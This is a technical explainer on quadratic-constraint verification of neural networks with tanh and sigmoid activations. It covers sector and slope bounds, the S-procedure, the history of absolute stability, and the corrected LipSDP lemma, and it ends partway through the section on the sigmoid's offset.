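# Quadratic constraints for sigmoid, tanh and other saturating activations

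## Saturating activations and the idea of a quadratic constraint

A saturating activation is a function in a neural network whose output levels off as its input becomes large in either direction. The two standard examples are the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the sigmoid. To prove that a network with such functions is safe, or that a machine it controls is stable, engineers often use a method from robust control, the branch of engineering that deals with imprecisely known components. They replace each function with quadratic inequalities that every point on its curve satisfies, then reason from the inequalities alone.

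### The neuron and its curve

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The sum x is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies a fixed scalar function φ, its activation, and outputs y = φ(x). Without activations, a network could represent only a linear map plus a constant, however many layers it had.

The hyperbolic tangent is tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ), with outputs between −1 and 1. The sigmoid, or logistic function, is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), with outputs between 0 and 1.

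| x | tanh(x) | slope of tanh | σ(x) | slope of σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.7616 | 0.4200 | 0.7311 | 0.1966 |
| 3 | 0.9951 | 0.0099 | 0.9526 | 0.0452 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.0002 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |

Tanh rises by less than 0.005 between x = 3 and x = 5. This flattening, in which the output nears a limit and the slope nears zero, is called saturation. The sigmoid saturates more slowly. Its slope at x = 5 is about 1/38 of its slope at 0, compared with about 1/5,500 for tanh.

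### Why inequalities stand in for the curve

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, define the verification problem as showing that a network maps every input in a set of possible inputs to an output in a set of acceptable outputs. For an image classifier, the inputs might be a photograph and every version of it with each pixel changed by at most some small ε. The acceptable outputs are then those in which the correct class has the highest score.

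Testing cannot verify a network on every input, because the input set is infinite. Exact methods exist for some networks, such as those with the ReLU activation, max(0, x). Its graph has two straight pieces, and a solver can work through the combinations of pieces, although in the worst case the effort grows exponentially with the size of the network. The graphs of tanh and the sigmoid have no straight pieces, so this approach does not work for them.

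A verifier of the kind that Fazlyab and colleagues propose therefore replaces the equation y = φ(x) with certain inequalities between x and y, which gives a problem that convex optimisation can handle. The true pairs (x, y) form a curve, and the inequalities describe a region that contains it. Anything that holds for every pair in the region also holds on the curve, so the method is sound, meaning that it never passes an unsafe network. It may also be loose, because the region contains pairs that the neuron cannot produce. The verifier rejects a safe network if one of those pairs violates the safety condition.

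### Sectors, slopes and the general form

Suppose that φ(0) = 0. The activation satisfies a sector bound [α, β], with α ≤ β, if its graph lies between the lines y = αx and y = βx. Written out directly, this takes two cases, because the steeper line is the upper one for positive x and the lower one for negative x. A product covers both:

(y − αx)(y − βx) ≤ 0.

Each factor is a linear expression in x and y that vanishes on one of the lines. Between the lines the factors have opposite signs, on whichever side of the origin the point lies, and outside the lines they have the same sign. Multiplying out and reversing the inequality gives

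(α + β)xy − αβx² − y² ≥ 0,

which is quadratic in the pair (x, y). Scholl (2026), in *A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability*, gives the geometric picture. If the left-hand side is the height of a surface over the plane, the surface has the shape of a saddle, and the sector is the part of the plane where the saddle stands at or above zero.

The function y = tanh(x) lies in the sector [0, 1], so y(x − y) ≥ 0. It also lies in the sector [−1, 1], where the inequality is x² − y² ≥ 0, but so does −tanh(x). In a feedback loop, the sign can determine whether a controller pushes a machine back towards its target or further away. Scholl points out that a symmetric sector does not distinguish a function from its negative, so a stability proof based on one may have to assume a much narrower sector.

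A sector bound compares each point of the graph with the origin only. It leaves the function free to wiggle. The function y = x(1 + sin x)/2 stays in the sector [0, 1], yet its slope at x = 2π is about 3.6. A slope restriction is stronger. It requires that the line through any two points of the graph, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), have a slope between α and β, and it has the same product form:

(y₁ − y₂ − α(x₁ − x₂))(y₁ − y₂ − β(x₁ − x₂)) ≤ 0.

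If φ(0) = 0, placing the second point at the origin turns this inequality into the sector bound. The inequality relates two points on one graph, so a verifier can also apply it to two different neurons with the same activation to link their outputs.

Both conditions are instances of a general definition. In the version that Fazlyab and colleagues use, an activation satisfies the quadratic constraint given by a symmetric matrix Q if

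vᵀQv ≥ 0, where v = (x, φ(x), 1),

for every x. For the sector [0, 1], the matrix Q has the entry −1 in the position for y², the entry 1/2 in each of the two positions for xy, and zeros elsewhere. The 1 at the end of v is an addition to the usual form in robust control. It lets the inequality contain linear and constant terms, and with them the limits of the output. If y always lies between l and u, then (y − l)(u − y) ≥ 0, which for tanh becomes the range constraint 1 − y² ≥ 0. The constant also makes room for sectors centred away from the origin, which the sigmoid needs because σ(0) = 1/2.

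For several neurons at once, x and φ(x) become vectors and the matrix Q grows to match. If two matrices each give a valid constraint, so does any sum of them with nonnegative weights.

### The S-procedure on one neuron

The S-procedure proves one quadratic inequality from others by adding them with nonnegative weights, called multipliers. A single neuron is enough to show it at work. Let y = tanh(x), let the pre-activation stay between −1/2 and 1/2, and let the claim be that the output stays between −1/2 and 1/2 too. Two facts are available: 1/4 − x² ≥ 0, from the input limits, and y(x − y) ≥ 0, from the sector. The proof is one line of algebra:

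1/4 − y² = 1·(1/4 − x²) + 2·y(x − y) + (x − y)².

The first two terms on the right are nonnegative by the two facts, and the last is a square. So 1/4 − y² ≥ 0, as claimed. The multipliers 1 and 2 form a certificate that anyone can check by multiplying out.

To find the multipliers in the first place, write them as unknowns λ and μ, replace 1/4 by an unknown bound t on y², and look at what remains:

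t − y² − λ(1/4 − x²) − μy(x − y).

This remainder must be nonnegative for all real x and y, including pairs that break the constraints. In terms of the vector (x, y, 1) it has the symmetric matrix

| | x | y | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | λ | −μ/2 | 0 |
| **y** | −μ/2 | μ − 1 | 0 |
| **1** | 0 | 0 | t − λ/4 |

and it is nonnegative everywhere exactly when this matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Minimising t under that condition is a semidefinite programme, here small enough to solve by hand. The upper-left block requires λ(μ − 1) ≥ μ²/4, which makes λ at least 1, with equality at μ = 2. The corner entry requires t ≥ λ/4. The smallest provable t is therefore 1/4, and the best provable bound on |y| is 1/2.

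The true maximum of |y| is tanh(1/2), about 0.462, so the neuron would meet a safety requirement of |y| ≤ 0.48. No choice of multipliers can prove this, because the pair (0.5, 0.5) satisfies both constraints but violates the requirement. The neuron never produces that pair, so the constraints describe it too loosely. A sector [0, 1] centred on the graph's point at x = 0.5 fixes this by excluding the pair.

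### From one neuron to a network

For a whole network the calculation has the same structure and more unknowns. Fazlyab and colleagues stack the input, the outputs of all the neurons and the constant 1 into one long vector, and look for matrices P and Q such that

M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalues. P carries the multipliers for the constraints on the input set, Q those for the constraints on the activations, and S encodes the safety condition, which holds when its quadratic expression is at most zero. The network's weights and biases enter the three terms as fixed numbers. Now multiply the whole sum from both sides by the stacked vector of an actual run of the network. The total is at most zero. The input term and the activation term are each at least zero, because a real run obeys the constraints. The safety term must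 then be at most zero, as required.

Since P and Q enter linearly, finding them is again a semidefinite programme, which standard interior-point solvers can handle. For example, the drone controller in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) has 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 tanh neurons, so the stacked vector would have 17 + 128 + 1 = 146 entries. One sector bound per neuron would require 128 multipliers, and a slope restriction between every two neurons would add another 8,128. Including more kinds of constraint tightens the result but takes more computation, and the user can choose which to include.

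Besides the shape of the region, the weighted sum is another source of looseness, because it may fail to prove a safety condition that the inequalities do imply. Pólik and Terlaky (2007) give a small example in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*. The inequalities u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 imply uv ≥ 1, but the S-procedure cannot prove it. Subtracting any positive multiple of u² − 1 or v² − 1 from uv − 1 leaves a negative square term, so the remainder is negative somewhere. If those two multipliers are zero, the remainder is −1 at u = v = 0.

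The S-procedure is lossless when there is only one constraint. Yakubovich proved this in 1971 with the S-lemma: if a quadratic constraint q ≥ 0 holds strictly at some point, then it implies another quadratic inequality p ≥ 0 exactly when p − λq is nonnegative everywhere for some λ ≥ 0. A network has at least one constraint per neuron, so the lemma does not guarantee losslessness for networks. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls the S-procedure "lossy" but ranks semidefinite programming among the leading efficient methods for bounding how sensitive a network's output is to its input.

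If a solver finds no certificate, we therefore know only that these constraints, combined in this way, do not prove safety. Showing that a network is unsafe requires an actual input that leads to a bad output.

### From Lur'e's problem to neural networks

Control engineers faced the same difficulty with servomotors and valves in the 1940s. Liberzon (2002), in *Absolute Stability of Dynamical Systems (Survey)*, dates the theory of absolute stability to a 1944 paper by Lur'e and Postnikov. They considered a linear system with one nonlinear component φ in its feedback loop, and assumed only that φ satisfies φ(0) = 0 and the sector bound [0, k], which is 0 ≤ φ(s)s ≤ ks². The problem of absolute stability is to find conditions under which the system returns to rest from every starting state, for every φ in the sector.

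A stability proof has to use the sector inequality itself, because a loop that is stable with every linear function in the sector may not be stable with every nonlinear one. Aizerman conjectured in 1949 that this could not happen, but Pliss found a third-order counterexample in 1956. Kalman proposed in 1957 that the conjecture would hold if the slope of φ were also limited. Barabanov proved this for systems up to order three, but it is false in general.

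Lur'e looked for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V that decreases along every trajectory. If V is quadratic in the state, its rate of change is jointly quadratic in the state and the output of φ, and it needs to be negative only for pairs inside the sector. The S-procedure can be used to check this condition. Pólik and Terlaky write that Lur'e and Postnikov were probably the first to use the S-procedure idea in practice, some 30 years before Yakubovich developed the theory.

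A second tradition treats components as operators on whole signals. *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems* (Zames, 1966) defines a component N as "inside the sector {α, β}" if the inner product of Nx − αx and Nx − βx, taken over the signal up to any time, is at most zero. For a component without memory, this means its graph lies between two lines, but the definition also covers components whose output depends on the past. Zames's circle theorem then gives a test for the linear part of the loop: when α is positive, its frequency response must avoid a disk centred halfway between −1/α and −1/β. For components with restricted slope, Zames sharpened the test with a frequency-dependent multiplier. The constant weights of the S-procedure are the simplest relatives of such multipliers.

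Megretski and Rantzer (1997), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, built a general framework on integral quadratic constraints. Such a constraint requires a quadratic expression in a component's input and output to have a nonnegative integral over time, whereas a sector bound requires a nonnegative value at every instant. *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2014) credits the original notion to Yakubovich. Scholl considers the integral approach more far-reaching, but notes that Lyapunov arguments have the advantage of still giving a regional result when the sector bound holds only near the equilibrium.

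None of these tests is exact. Popov's frequency test of 1959–61 covered so many cases that specialists believed it was very close to the exact condition. In 1967, Yakubovich constructed an absolutely stable system that fails it. *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails* (2026) shows that absolutely stable systems can also fail a much stronger test that uses the slope restriction.

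Researchers began applying these methods to neural networks in the 1990s. Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1997), in *NLq theory*, wrote recurrent networks, which feed their state back at each time step, as alternating linear maps and sector-bounded nonlinearities, and added a stability condition to training. Fazlyab and colleagues used the method to verify feedforward networks in 2019. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) returned to Lur'e's setting with a neural network in the loop, and described tanh by sectors that hold on a limited interval or are centred away from the origin. The approach is still used alongside newer ones. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) compares a semidefinite test of this type with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that carries bounds through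 the network layer by layer.

### Where saturating functions appear today

In large language models, saturating functions mostly serve as gates and limiters. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) compared over 30 variants of models with 1.7 and 15 billion parameters and found the largest improvement from a sigmoid gate placed after attention, the step that combines information from different positions in a text. The gate multiplies each number in the attention output by a factor between 0 and 1. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) describes this gate as a contraction, which can be written as a quadratic constraint. If the gate turns y into z = gy with 0 ≤ g ≤ 1, then z(y − z) ≥ 0, which is the constraint for the sector [0, 1].

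Some mixture-of-experts models also use sigmoids when choosing which few specialised subnetworks, called experts, will process each piece of text. Of the five models in *Diagnosing Overhead in Dispatch Operations* (2026), Nemotron-30B-A3B scores its 128 experts with sigmoids, and the other four use softmax, which makes the scores sum to one.

Designers use tanh to cap a number smoothly. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 passes its raw scores z through c·tanh(z/c), with c = 50 in the attention layers and c = 30 at the output. With c = 30, a score of 10 becomes 9.6 and a score of 100 becomes 29.9. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces each normalisation layer, which rescales the numbers between blocks, with γ·tanh(αx) + β, where the model learns α, β and γ. Those transformers keep their ordinary activations, such as ReLU and its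 smooth variant GELU, which do not level off for large positive inputs.

Recurrent networks have relied on saturation for longer. The classic gated cells, the LSTM and the GRU, use sigmoids to set how much of the old state is kept at each step and tanh to bound the new content. Recurrent networks are still used in control. *RAPTOR* (2025) presents a single recurrent policy meant to fly almost any quadrotor without retraining. Recurrent layers have also returned to language models in new forms. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 30 of the 40 layers are Gated Delta Networks, which update a running memory through gates.

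The semidefinite method suits small controllers best because their matrices stay small. Hardware often requires controllers to be this small. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) targets microcontrollers with only kilobytes of memory, where common policies with hidden layers of up to 512 × 512 units do not fit. Some small controllers use activations that do not saturate, such as the flight controller in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), which has hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLU neurons and fits in 50 kilobytes. But tanh is common, as in the 64-by-64 quadrotor policy above, which runs at 100 steps per second. *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025) applies the whole scheme to a tanh network that steers a reaction-diffusion process from its boundary. Interval arithmetic limits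 each pre-activation, and a sector bound valid on that interval then replaces each tanh in the stability proof.

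## Sector and slope bounds for tanh

The single-neuron proof above took the sector [0, 1] for tanh as given. It follows from the derivative. Write tanh(x) as sinh(x)/cosh(x), and the quotient rule gives

tanh′(x) = (cosh²(x) − sinh²(x))/cosh²(x) = 1 − tanh²(x).

Since tanh(x) lies strictly between −1 and 1, its square is at least 0 and less than 1. The derivative is tanh′(x) = 1 − tanh²(x), so 0 < tanh′(x) ≤ 1, and the slope equals 1 only at the origin, where tanh(x) = 0.

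### From the derivative to the two bounds

The slope of the line through two points of the graph is the average of the derivative over the interval between them. For tanh, the derivative is positive everywhere and below 1 everywhere except at one point, so the average lies strictly between 0 and 1. If Δx and Δy are the differences between the two inputs and between the two outputs, then Δy has the same sign as Δx and is smaller in size. The numbers Δy and Δx − Δy therefore have the same sign, and

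Δy(Δx − Δy) ≥ 0.

This is the slope restriction [0, 1] in product form. Since tanh(0) = 0, taking the origin as the second point gives the sector bound y(x − y) ≥ 0. The same matrix represents both inequalities. For the pair (Δx, Δy) it is

| | Δx | Δy |
|---|---|---|
| **Δx** | 0 | 1 |
| **Δy** | 1 | −2 |

and the quadratic expression that it defines is 2Δy(Δx − Δy). Most papers keep the factor of 2, which avoids fractions and makes no difference to the inequality.

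Neither sector constant, 0 or 1, can be improved for all inputs at once. An upper limit β below 1 fails near the origin, because the line from the origin to the point of the graph at x has slope 0.9967 at x = 0.1, and its slope approaches 1 as x shrinks to 0. For large x, the slope of this line falls below any lower limit α above 0. The output never exceeds 1, so the slope is less than 1/x, which is less than α once x is larger than 1/α. The curve itself flattens much faster than these lines do. At x = 10 the line still has slope 0.1, but the slope of the curve is about 8 × 10⁻⁹. Better constants exist on a limited interval of inputs.

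The functions y = 0 and y = x, whose slopes are the two limits, satisfy every inequality in this section. Any property proved from these inequalities therefore also holds if some of the tanh neurons are replaced by y = 0 and others by y = x.

### A sector bound without a slope bound

The function x(1 + sin x)/2, which stays in the sector [0, 1] although its slope does not, looks nothing like an activation. But the same thing can happen with a function that closely resembles tanh. Take φ(x) = tanh(x³). It is odd, it increases everywhere, and it saturates at −1 and 1. The ratio φ(x)/x is never negative and stays below 0.8, so φ lies in the sector [0, 1] with room to spare. Yet between x = 0.7 and x = 1 its output rises from 0.330 to 0.762, which is a slope of 1.44. For these two points

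Δy(Δx − Δy) = 0.431 × (0.3 − 0.431) ≈ −0.057,

so the slope restriction fails.

The difference between the sector and slope bounds matters when a proof compares two inputs. Under the sector bound alone, the output at x = 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, and so could the output at x = 1.001. The outputs of two nearly equal inputs could therefore differ by 1, so the sector bound doesn't imply a finite Lipschitz constant. It is enough to show that a system returns to an equilibrium at the origin, because such a proof compares each state only with that equilibrium.

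### One multiplier per neuron

In a layer of n tanh neurons, each has its own inequality yᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ 0. Multiplying them by weights λᵢ ≥ 0 and adding gives one inequality for the layer,

yᵀT(x − y) ≥ 0,

where T is the diagonal matrix with λ₁, …, λₙ on its diagonal. A larger λᵢ means that the proof relies more heavily on neuron i. For two runs of the network on different inputs, the slope restriction gives the same expression in differences, ΔyᵀT(Δx − Δy) ≥ 0. Neither version requires the neurons to share an activation, as long as each activation meets the bound separately.

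The version in differences has the practical advantage that biases cancel. A layer's pre-activations are Wh + b, where h is the output of the previous layer, so the difference between two runs is WΔh. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) use this form for networks inside feedback loops in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, and list tanh among the activations covered. They compare pairs of trajectories because nonzero biases can move or remove a system's equilibrium, which leaves a sector bound without a fixed point to refer to. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) uses the same diagonal weights for activations with slopes in any interval [k₁, k₂].

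A network with two neurons shows what the weights can do. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, give a small tanh network that imitates the cosine between −π/2 and π/2 with an error of at most 0.0843. Since tanh is odd, we can flip the signs of some weights and write it as

f(u) = tanh(u + 1) − tanh(u − 1) − 1/2,

with pre-activations x₁ = u + 1 and x₂ = u − 1. The simplest bound on its Lipschitz constant multiplies the norms of the two weight vectors, √2 and √2, which gives 2. To do better, compare two inputs that differ by d. Both pre-activations change by d. If the outputs of the neurons change by a and b, the network's output changes by a − b, and

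d² − (a − b)² = 2·a(d − a) + 2·b(d − b) + (d − a − b)².

The slope restriction makes the first two terms on the right nonnegative, and the third is a square, so |a − b| ≤ |d| and the Lipschitz constant of f is at most 1. The actual constant, the steepest slope of f, is about 0.93. Changing the weights cannot give a bound below 1, because both constraints allow a = d and b = 0, the case where the first neuron is linear and the second is constant.

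Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, turned the search for such weights into a semidefinite programme called LipSDP. For activations with slopes between 0 and 1 and one hidden layer, with weight matrices W⁰ before it and W¹ after it, the programme looks for the smallest ρ such that

ρ‖Δu‖² − ‖W¹Δy‖² − 2ΔyᵀT(W⁰Δu − Δy)

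is nonnegative for all real vectors Δu and Δy. The square root of ρ is then a Lipschitz bound. In the example, ρ = 1 and both weights are 1.

### Coupling neurons that share the function

Diagonal weights ignore the fact that all the neurons apply the same function. Because they do, the slope restriction also holds between any two neurons in a single run:

(yᵢ − yⱼ)((xᵢ − xⱼ) − (yᵢ − yⱼ)) ≥ 0.

If two neurons both have pre-activation 1, the sector bounds allow one to output 1 and the other 0. The coupled constraint rules this out because its left-hand side would be 1 × (0 − 1) = −1, and in general it forces equal pre-activations to give equal outputs.

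For the cosine network, the coupled constraint gives a tighter lower limit on the output than the sector bounds and the range constraints |y₁| ≤ 1 and |y₂| ≤ 1. The network's pre-activations always differ by 2, so the coupled constraint gives 0 ≤ y₁ − y₂ ≤ 2, and the output must lie between −0.5 and 1.5 for every input u. At u = 2, the sector and range constraints permit y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1, which would give an output of −1.5, while the true output is −0.27. Over all inputs, the true output ranges from 1.02 at u = 0 down towards −0.5, so the lower limit from the coupled constraint is the best possible.

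The coupled neurons can be in different layers. Fazlyab and colleagues, who include these constraints in their safety verification method, write that the constraints can considerably reduce looseness, especially in deep networks. But they also found in experiments that most of the pairs were redundant, and they could not tell in advance which ones would help.

Tanh permits further constraints because it is odd, meaning that tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). If (xⱼ, yⱼ) is on the graph, so is (−xⱼ, −yⱼ). Using this mirrored point in the coupled constraint changes the minus signs to plus signs:

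(yᵢ + yⱼ)((xᵢ + xⱼ) − (yᵢ + yⱼ)) ≥ 0.

With pre-activations 1 and −1, the constraint with plus signs rules out the outputs 1 and 0, which the sector bounds and the first coupled constraint both allow. ReLU gives these outputs, so a verifier cannot use the constraint with plus signs for ReLU. For n tanh neurons there are n sector bounds and n(n − 1)/2 coupled constraints of each of the two kinds, for a total of n² constraints. The quadrotor controller with 128 neurons would have 16,384.

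### Which weight matrices are valid

Adding the sector bounds and coupled constraints with nonnegative weights again gives yᵀT(x − y) ≥ 0, but T now has nonzero off-diagonal entries. A constraint with minus signs and weight λ adds λ to two diagonal entries and −λ to the two entries that link the neurons. If the sum contains only these constraints and sector bounds, every off-diagonal entry of T is zero or negative, and every row sum is nonnegative. Constraints with plus signs also allow positive off-diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry must then be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

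The control literature calls matrices of the first kind "doubly hyperdominant" and those of the second kind "doubly dominant". "Doubly" means that the columns must meet the same condition as the rows. *On Dual of LMIs for Absolute Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Feedback Systems* (2024) and *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems* (2025) use both classes, but use the larger one only for odd functions. The 2025 paper credits the underlying result to Fetzer and Scherer (2017).

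These definitions do not require a symmetric matrix, and with three or more neurons this brings in constraints that sums of pairs cannot produce. The simplest one comes from the rearrangement inequality. If two lists of numbers are in the same order, multiplying them entry by entry and adding gives the largest total that any pairing can reach. As x increases, tanh(x) increases, and so does x − tanh(x), whose derivative is tanh²(x). So the outputs yᵢ and the gaps zᵢ = xᵢ − yᵢ are always in the same order, and for three neurons

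y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + y₃z₃ ≥ y₁z₂ + y₂z₃ + y₃z₁.

The right-hand side contains y₁z₂ but not y₂z₁. A sum of pair constraints contains both with the same weight, so the S-procedure cannot derive this inequality from the pair constraints, even though the inequality holds whenever they do. *Zames-Falb Multipliers* (2021) describes the general version of the step from x to x − y. Engineers rearrange the system so that its function is simply increasing, which lets them apply a theorem about increasing functions to a slope-restricted one.

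### From one signal to many neurons

Control engineers first used this kind of coupling across time. A single component in a feedback loop applies the same function at every moment, so its values at times t and t − τ are two points of one graph, just like the values of two neurons. According to Carrasco, Turner and Heath, O'Shea proposed the resulting class of multipliers in 1966, and Zames and Falb formalised it in 1968. For an increasing function with φ(0) = 0 and signals of finite energy, the basic inequality is

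∫ y(t)x(t − τ) dt ≤ ∫ y(t)x(t) dt,

which is the rearrangement inequality for a signal and a delayed copy of it. Combining several delays gives

∫ y(t)(x(t) − h₁x(t − τ₁) − h₂x(t − τ₂) − …) dt ≥ 0,

where the weights h₁, h₂, … are nonnegative and add up to less than 1. Heath, Das and Carrasco (2025), in *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities*, set out the full definition, which also allows a continuous spread of delays. If the function is odd, the weights may have either sign, as long as their absolute values add up to less than 1. This is the condition for doubly dominant matrices carried over to time, with 1 as the diagonal entry and the weights as the rest of the row.

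Zames and Falb proved their result for one scalar function. *Zames-Falb multipliers for MIMO nonlinearities* (Safonov and Kulkarni, 2000) recounts that they also conjectured that it might extend to functions with several inputs and outputs. A layer of neurons is a special case of such a function, in which the same scalar function is repeated. In *New results for analysis of systems with repeated nonlinearities*, D'Amato and colleagues (2001) derived integral quadratic constraints for this case and obtained less conservative stability tests than earlier ones. In *All multipliers for repeated monotone nonlinearities*, Kulkarni and Safonov (2002) found the largest class of linear time-invariant multipliers that is valid for every repeated increasing function. They applied their results to problems including anti-windup, which corrects controllers whose motors or valves have reached their limits.

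The coupled constraints also fully describe which finite sets of points can lie on an increasing function. If the inputs and outputs of every pair of points are in the same order, joining neighbouring points with straight lines gives an increasing function through them all. (Two points with the same input and different outputs first need a tiny shift.) *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers* (2021) builds its exact characterisation of increasing functions on this construction. Any remaining looseness for a tanh network must then come from the weighted sum, or from the constraints covering a large class of functions rather than tanh alone.

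### Why coupling fails between two runs

A Lipschitz bound compares two runs of a network, and here the coupled constraints led to an error. LipSDP originally came in three variants. LipSDP-Layer used one weight per layer, LipSDP-Neuron used one per neuron, and LipSDP-Network added the coupling weights for all pairs of neurons. For the last variant, Fazlyab and colleagues stated a lemma according to which ΔyᵀT(Δx − Δy) ≥ 0 holds with coupling weights in T as well. For two neurons, that would mean

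(Δy₁ − Δy₂)((Δx₁ − Δx₂) − (Δy₁ − Δy₂)) ≥ 0.

Pauli and colleagues showed that the lemma is false, using the cosine network as a counterexample. Both of its pre-activations change by the same amount, so Δx₁ − Δx₂ = 0 and the inequality becomes −(Δy₁ − Δy₂)² ≥ 0. This holds only if Δy₁ = Δy₂, which would mean that the network's output never changes. With the coupling weight set to 1 and the other weights to 0, LipSDP-Network therefore certifies every positive number as a Lipschitz bound.

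Moving the input from u = 0 to u = 1 shows the failure in numbers.

| | at u = 0 | at u = 1 | change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| y₁ | 0.762 | 0.964 | 0.202 |
| x₂ | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| y₂ | −0.762 | 0 | 0.762 |
| f | 1.023 | 0.464 | −0.559 |

The first neuron is moving into saturation while the second is coming out of it, so the same change in pre-activation produces very different changes in output. The left-hand side of the supposed inequality is −0.559², or about −0.31. The separate constraint for each neuron still holds, because 0.202 × 0.798 and 0.762 × 0.238 are both positive.

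The proof wrongly applies the coupled constraint for one repeated function to neurons whose functions can differ. Fazlyab and colleagues fixed the first run and described each neuron by how its output changes when its pre-activation changes by δ, which is φ(xᵢ + δ) − φ(xᵢ). As a function of δ, this is zero at δ = 0 and has slopes between 0 and 1, as required. But this function also depends on xᵢ, so two neurons with different pre-activations in the first run have different functions. The points (Δx₁, Δy₁) and (Δx₂, Δy₂) then lie on two different graphs, and the slope bounds do not apply to the line between them. *Exponential Stability Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2017) had already noted, two years before LipSDP, that its own coupled inequality generally fails when the functions differ, and that the multipliers must then be diagonal.

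Reducing the coupling weight would not repair the lemma unless the weight became zero. Let neuron i start at the origin, where a small change Δxᵢ passes through almost unaltered, and let neuron j be deep in saturation, where its output hardly responds to a change Δxⱼ. With all other neurons fixed, the only nonzero entry of Δy is Δxᵢ and the only nonzero entry of Δx − Δy is Δxⱼ, up to relative errors that we can make arbitrarily small. The expression ΔyᵀT(Δx − Δy) then reduces to Tᵢⱼ·Δxᵢ·Δxⱼ. Reversing the sign of Δxⱼ reverses the sign of this product, so it can be nonnegative in both cases only if Tᵢⱼ = 0. The same argument applies to every pair of neurons and to the constraints with plus signs. Therefore, if the pre-activations can take any values, the only valid matrices of this form are diagonal.

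Pauli and colleagues also demonstrate the error for ReLU, using pre-activations of (0, 1) in one run and (−1.5, 0) in the other. The lemma requires the coupled expression to be nonnegative, but with the factor of 2 included it equals −3 (the paper prints −2).

Their correction was to restrict T to diagonal matrices, which removes LipSDP-Network and leaves the other two variants. *ECLipsE* (2024), a faster method built on the same condition, notes that both remain valid. The correction also casts doubt on one of the original findings. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that LipSDP-Network's bounds almost matched a simple lower estimate, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, and took this as a sign of accuracy. In the cosine network, that product is 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0 and the faulty bound is also 0, although the true Lipschitz constant is 0.93.

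Control theorists already knew this problem for signals that vary over time. Heath and colleagues point out that O'Shea–Zames–Falb multipliers need not remain valid for differences between two signals. These multipliers can be used to prove that a feedback loop has finite gain, meaning that its output energy is at most a fixed multiple of its input energy. In one known example with such a proof, a small change in the input can still lead to a large change in the output. Zames had argued that a definition of stability should rule out systems "critically sensitive to small changes in inputs", and Heath and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that the definition in his 1968 paper with Falb does not. *Incremental Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-time Positive Luré Systems* (2025) also warns that multipliers of this type may give invalid certificates for incremental gains, the feedback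 counterpart of Lipschitz constants.

Recent work on Lipschitz bounds follows the correction. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) states the LipSDP theorem with a diagonal T and notes how this differs from the original. Wang and colleagues also use one nonnegative weight per neuron. A comparison of two runs can still exploit the shared activation if the constraints use the pre-activations themselves. Two runs of a network with n neurons give 2n points on the graph of tanh, and a coupled constraint is valid for any two of them, including neuron i in the first run and neuron j in the second. The semidefinite programme is then larger, because it must carry both runs in full instead of their difference, and the biases no longer cancel.

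## The sigmoid's nonzero value at the origin and the shift it needs

For tanh, the sector bound followed from the slope restriction by taking the origin as the second point. The sigmoid also has a slope restriction, but its graph passes through (0, 1/2), so the origin cannot be the second point.

### The slope interval [0, 1/4]

Differentiating σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) gives

σ′(x) = e⁻ˣ/(1 + e⁻ˣ)² = [1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)]·[e⁻ˣ/(1 + e⁻ˣ)].

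The first factor is σ(x) and the second is 1 − σ(x), so σ′ = σ(1 − σ). With u = σ(x), the derivative is

u(1 − u) = 1/4 − (u − 1/2)².

Since u lies strictly between 0 and 1, this is positive and at most 1/4, and it equals 1/4 only at u = 1/2, where x = 0. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) finds the maximum in essentially this way, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses the mean value theorem to pass from the derivative to the line through two points. The slope of that line is also between 0 and 1/4, so for any two points of the graph

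Δy(Δx/4 − Δy) ≥ 0.

The slope bounds 0 and 1/4 cannot be tightened for unrestricted inputs. The slope between two points approaches 1/4 as both points approach x = 0, and approaches 0 as both move far from x = 0.

### Why no sector through the origin works

The tanh constraint y(x − y) ≥ 0 does not hold for the sigmoid y = σ(x). At x = 0 the left-hand side is 1/2 × (−1/2) = −1/4, and it is negative for every input below about 0.659, the point where σ(x) = x. A proof that used this constraint could certify an unsafe network as safe.

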